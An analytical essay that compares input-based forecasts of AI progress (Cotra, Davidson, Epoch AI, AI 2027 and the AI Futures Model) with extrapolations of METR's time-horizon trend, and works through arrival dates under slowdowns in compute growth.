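AI can shorten the research stage, but much of the remaining lag doesn't depend on the speed of analysis or coding. Suppose a new method takes twelve months to reach customers: three months of coding and analysis, three of waiting for experiments, three for the final training run and three to prepare the release. Making the coding and analysis ten times as fast cuts the total to just over nine months. AI may also speed up the release work, and faster code gets more out of each chip, but buildings and power stations still take as long to construct.

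When AI does the research, there is also a new delay between a laboratory first having a better model and that model's help showing up in a successor. dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long, because researchers need time to learn to use a much better model and the next one takes time to train. Improvements to pretraining should appear later than those to reinforcement learning, at a guess by three to six months. Starting the new trend ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, instead of immediately, changed its slope only from 1.63 to 1.69 times the earlier one, which is too small a difference to tell a short delay from none.

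The longer this delay, the more slowly the loop speeds up progress. If each pass through the loop takes nine months and the product of the elasticities is 0.6, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency grows to about 16 per cent after nine months and 19 per cent after eighteen, and eventually approaches 24 per cent. A forecaster who measures the effect after the first pass would miss more than half of the gain beyond the initial 10 per cent.

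Changes in AI labour are also harder to foresee than changes in other inputs. Forecasters can estimate from construction sites and contracts roughly how much compute a laboratory will have in two years, but the laboratory can decide within days how much of that compute to use for running AI researchers. According to dprkay, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most doubled their spending on it in five weeks in the summer of 2026, to at least $7,500 a day each.

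## How well have input-based forecasts of AI done?

Since at least the 1980s, forecasters have tried to use computing power to predict when human-level AI will arrive. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers' operations per second with the brain's and predicted human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, rates the approach's record as surprisingly good. That rating is generous, since Moravec's first date was at least sixteen years too early and nobody yet knows whether the other dates are right.

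Newer forecasts are easier to score because they project their inputs year by year. Most predict the year when effective compute will pass some threshold. A wrong date can therefore come from errors in the inputs, the returns to research (how much it improves efficiency) or the threshold.

### Thresholds taken from the brain

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She asked when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the compute required from biological comparisons, ranging from the computing a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations, to all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She put most of her weight on the compute needed to train a network roughly the size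 of a brain. Her median date was 2050.

Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years afterwards. She expected the price of compute to halve about every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. The forecast has no lag, because a model counts as trained in the year someone can pay for it. It also leaves out returns to research effort, since algorithms improve at a fixed rate however many people work on them.

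Cotra's spending figure was about right. OpenAI spent at most about $650 million on the final training runs of all the models it released in 2024, based on its reported cloud bill and Denain and Wu's estimate of the share that went to final runs. The large error was in algorithms. At the rate Cotra forecast, they would have been about four times as efficient in 2025 as in 2020. If the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, which is the 2024 estimate for language models, they would have been about 180 times as efficient. Even a twofold yearly gain, near the bottom of the published range, would have made them 32 times as efficient.

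Under Cotra's assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. If training compute and efficiency each triple every year instead, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a threshold a million times above today's level is just over six years away rather than fifteen. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, partly because she had changed her threshold as well as her inputs. She had come to think that a system able to automate research would be transformative enough.

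Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) based its compute threshold on language models. As a model's pretraining loss falls, a reader needs a longer passage to tell its writing from a person's. Epoch AI used the known relationship between loss and compute to calculate how much training a model would need before readers couldn't tell its writing from a person's, even in a passage as long as a substantial piece of work. It treated this amount as an upper limit on the threshold. It projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress much as Cotra did, also without a lag. Its median forecast was the early 2030s.

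Nobody can score the early-2030s forecast yet, but its loss-based threshold already looks weak. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with almost no change in loss. A threshold defined by loss doesn't capture that kind of improvement, so the forecast date is, if anything, too late.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) kept a brain-based threshold but made algorithmic progress depend on research. It divides software and chip research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. Research effort depends on the share of tasks AI has taken over, the compute for experiments and the compute for running AI workers. A version of the Jones law then converts this effort into efficiency. The model is one of the few forecasts with an explicit lag, allowing about a year before newly designed chips come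 into use. With Davidson's own settings, it forecast 2040.

According to the AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and the same model with updated data gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This is the clearest evidence of where such errors come from, because Davidson's method and threshold stayed the same while better figures for compute and algorithmic progress moved the date by about a decade.

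Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) has a similar structure and gives 2034 with its median settings. Its main new feature is that investors choose how much to spend by weighing the cost of compute against the output AI will produce later. Rapid expansion costs extra, which has some of the same effect as a lag. With the default settings, the optimal investment was far above what companies spent in 2025. That is what investors should spend if they believe the model, which makes it a poor forecast of their actual spending.

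### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030* extends the trends in investment, compute and benchmark scores to the end of the decade. By then, the largest training clusters would cost more than $100 billion and the largest runs would use over a thousand times GPT-4's compute. The report assumes that scores will stay on trend if inputs do. It does not model a lag or estimate returns separately, and it gives no date for human-level AI.

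Total spending has kept up with this projection, but the size of individual runs apparently hasn't. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four years of fourfold annual growth would make the largest run of 2026 about 256 times as big, or 5 × 10²⁷. Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ for most of its 2026 models, at most about five times GPT-4's compute. Capabilities rose faster than before over the same period, so a forecaster who relied on the size of the largest run would have overestimated its compute and underestimated the capabilities that a given amount of compute would produce.

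Lifland and Kokotajlo reached a similar view of the industry as a whole in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). Their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, though they were very uncertain.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Lifland and Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, were grading their own work. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over all coding in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. It is unusually easy to score because it gives numbers along the way.

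| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Compute, apart from the largest run | – | Mostly on pace |
| Time horizon at 80 per cent success | Graph with an error in it | 0.66 times the pace of the graph |
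| The same, corrected | Typical run of the model | 1.04 times the pace |

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that, averaged over all the measures, the world was moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Revenue and compute were close to the scenario. The amount by which AI sped up research was well behind, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025.

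Like the scenario, participants in a 2025 forecasting survey overestimated benchmark progress. They expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88 per cent by the end of the year, and it was 81. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The group's later AI Futures Model combines projected inputs with a benchmark. The inputs are the leading company's compute and staff, plus AI's help with coding and with "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, a system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The forecasters set the threshold by guessing what time horizon such a system would need and working out the corresponding effective compute. If every input stayed on trend, the result would be close to a plain extension of METR's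 chart. It differs when compute growth or hiring slows, or when AI speeds up research.

In December 2025, Lifland's settings put the Automated Coder in late 2030. He pushed this back to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of data, with a one in ten chance that it would come after 2085. The group's April 2025 model had put a similar but slightly stronger system in 2027 or 2028. Most of this delay of three to five years came from the forecasters' decision to assume that AI would help research less before it could do all the coding, and little came from new evidence.

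The dates then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and had cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years of work to one. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the lower threshold brought the date forward by about six months. The rest of the change came mostly from the faster trend.

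Doubts about that threshold led the AI Futures Project to try two others in August 2026, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. The revenue version uses the finding that a leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. For the speed-up version, Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. If programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported, it would take 13 months.

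All the methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they already had a date in mind, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

The August version also added a lag. Better algorithms had previously raised capability at once, but now they did so only after a new AI system had been trained with them. This somewhat slowed progress after full automation. The compute and staffing series still dated from December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more investment than they included.

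Three months later METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up in research due to AI. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group had revised its estimate of the pace of AI-assisted research downwards in 2025, and this was now the quantity it had most underestimated.

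To update the forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary, was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

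The February 2027 date deserves little weight because the filter discards more than 96 per cent of the runs of a model that had just failed, and keeps those that got the speed-up right, regardless of why. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, makes the dates later. If the speed-up were 1.3, the low end of METR's range for the overall acceleration, the August forecast would also have missed by much less.

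| Forecast | Inputs projected | Lag | Returns to research | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Cost of the largest run, chip prices | None | Fixed rate of algorithmic progress | 2050 |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | Cost of the largest run, chip prices | None | Fixed rate of algorithmic progress | Early 2030s |
| Davidson, 2023 | Compute, human and AI researchers | About a year for new chip designs | Jones law | 2040 |
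| GATE, 2025 | Investment that pays best | Extra cost of fast expansion | Jones law | 2034 |
| AI in 2030, 2025 | Investment and compute | None | Trend continues | None given |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Compute, staff, AI labour | None until August 2026 | Jones law plus research taste | 2029 to 2032 |

The milestones differ, so the dates in the last column are only roughly comparable.

### Extending the benchmark trend

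The obvious alternative to all these models is to extrapolate METR's exponential trend in AI time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The AI Futures Project expects growth to become faster than exponential eventually, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

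GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. A 40-hour working week is 4.1 doublings longer. Models would reach it in January 2028 at the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, or in December 2026 at a four-month doubling time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at about a working week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

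The four-month trend was therefore right to within a couple of months, and it needed no data on inputs. But a forecaster had to choose it over the longer-term trend. When METR first published the chart in March 2025, the evidence for a faster trend since 2024 came from six models.

In January 2026, Cotra raised her median forecast for the end of the year to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. This was between the two trends, the older of which implied somewhat under 20 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, she wrote that 24 looked much too conservative and guessed more than 100. The outcome so far lies between her two forecasts.

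Measurement error makes all of these scores less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At a seven-month doubling time, that shift equals about eight months of progress. The old trend missed by fourteen months, so measurement error could explain much of the miss, but not all of it.

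Input-based models had little chance to beat time trends while compute grew steadily, for the same reason that production-based cost curves barely beat them for other technologies. The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker covers a change in the inputs, where input-based models could have an advantage.

### If compute slows down

Their rule, that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, comes from two equations. Write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experiment compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The first equation is:

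growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The second is the long-run form of the Jones law, which applies after an adjustment period of months at present growth rates:

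growth of A = r × growth of E

If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the two combine to give:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

One estimate of r for OpenAI is about 0.95, which makes the constant γ × (1 + r) about 0.9. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which implies a constant of about 1, close to the estimated value.

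Whitfill and colleagues then use OpenAI's spending plans as an input. A slowdown delays distant milestones most, because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

| Milestone | Success rate | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

The result depends on γ staying constant as compute grows. A version in which γ falls with scale fits the Llama and Qwen models slightly better, and it raises the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to doubt a constant γ. He re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes,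 so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their progress since then is more impressive than the chart suggests.

The assumption that the shares spent on experiments and training stay constant is another weak point. The paper shows that changes in these shares cause no error if spending on experiments is about r times spending on training, which is a roughly even split with r near 1. But Denain and Wu put final runs at about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, and Whitfill and colleagues also use a tenth in one of their checks. If experiment compute grew fourfold a year and training compute twofold, the formula would overstate the growth of the time horizon by more than a quarter.

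Leaving out researchers matters less, as long as they are human. When OpenAI's staff, growing 1.6-fold a year, is included as a separate input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Leaving out AI systems that do research could matter more, because their number could keep rising while chip purchases slow. The paper acknowledges that its assumption rules out an acceleration driven by software alone.

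In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's findings at Anthropic count against this strict view. He says extra research labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress there without running into a shortage of compute, though he still thinks a shortage could slow progress later. Tadepalli's argument that Anthropic also bought much more research compute weakens Davidson's argument.

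So far the model has predicted slower progress than has occurred. Even without a slowdown in compute growth, it predicted a one-week horizon in early 2028, as the old trend did. The compute projection can't be responsible, since the slowdown in OpenAI's plans begins only around 2028. The error is in the constant that links compute growth to horizon growth. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. If compute grows between three- and 4.5-fold a year, the constant is now between 1.5 and 2.1, up from about 1. The most likely causes are reasoning models and AI's help with research, neither of which is in the equations.

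### A worked arrival date

The proportional rule can still be useful with the newer trend. If the time horizon is 40 hours on 20 November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, reaching one working year (2,000 hours) requires 50-fold growth, which is 5.64 doublings or 20.3 months. That puts the milestone in late July 2028 if compute growth continues.

If compute growth halves on 1 January 2028, for instance from fourfold a year to twofold, and this slows the horizon's growth immediately, the milestone arrives in late February 2029. By the start of 2028 the horizon has doubled 3.71 times, to about 525 hours. The remaining 1.93 doublings take 7.2 months each, or 13.9 months in all.

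With a one-year lag, the old rate lasts until January 2029. Models pass 2,000 hours before then, and the date is again July 2028.

| Time horizon | Compute growth continues | Halves in 2028, no lag | Halves in 2028, one-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | July 2027 | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | February 2029 | July 2028 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | July 2029 | February 2031 | February 2030 |

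Halving the growth rate doubles the time remaining to reach a given horizon, so the delay equals the time that would have remained on the old trend when the slowdown took effect. That is seven months for the one-year horizon and nineteen months for the ten-year horizon. A one-year lag shortens the delay by up to twelve months.

The starting figures matter at least as much as the lag. If METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the July 2028 date moves by about four months either way. A 10 per cent error in the doubling time moves it by two months. If growth fell back to the seven-month doubling time, the one-year horizon would arrive in March 2030 even with no slowdown in compute. The choice of trend therefore changes the date by about 19 months, while the lag changes it by seven.

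The date also applies only to tasks like METR's. Naam finds that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI, a gap of about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, models would reach a one-year horizon on work inside OpenAI about 18 months later, in early 2030, but Naam finds that it is widening. The gap was even larger for the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose time horizons were 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's.

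Cotra, however, suggests that an AI system that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might get through projects of any size, if AI systems could divide up the work and keep good enough records. Very few jobs take a year in the way that debugging one fault takes an hour, because people can divide a large software project into pieces that take a few weeks. She doubts that this will fully work, since breaking up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. On the latest trend, models reach an 80-hour horizon at 50 per cent success in March 2027, well before a 2028 slowdown in compute could affect them.
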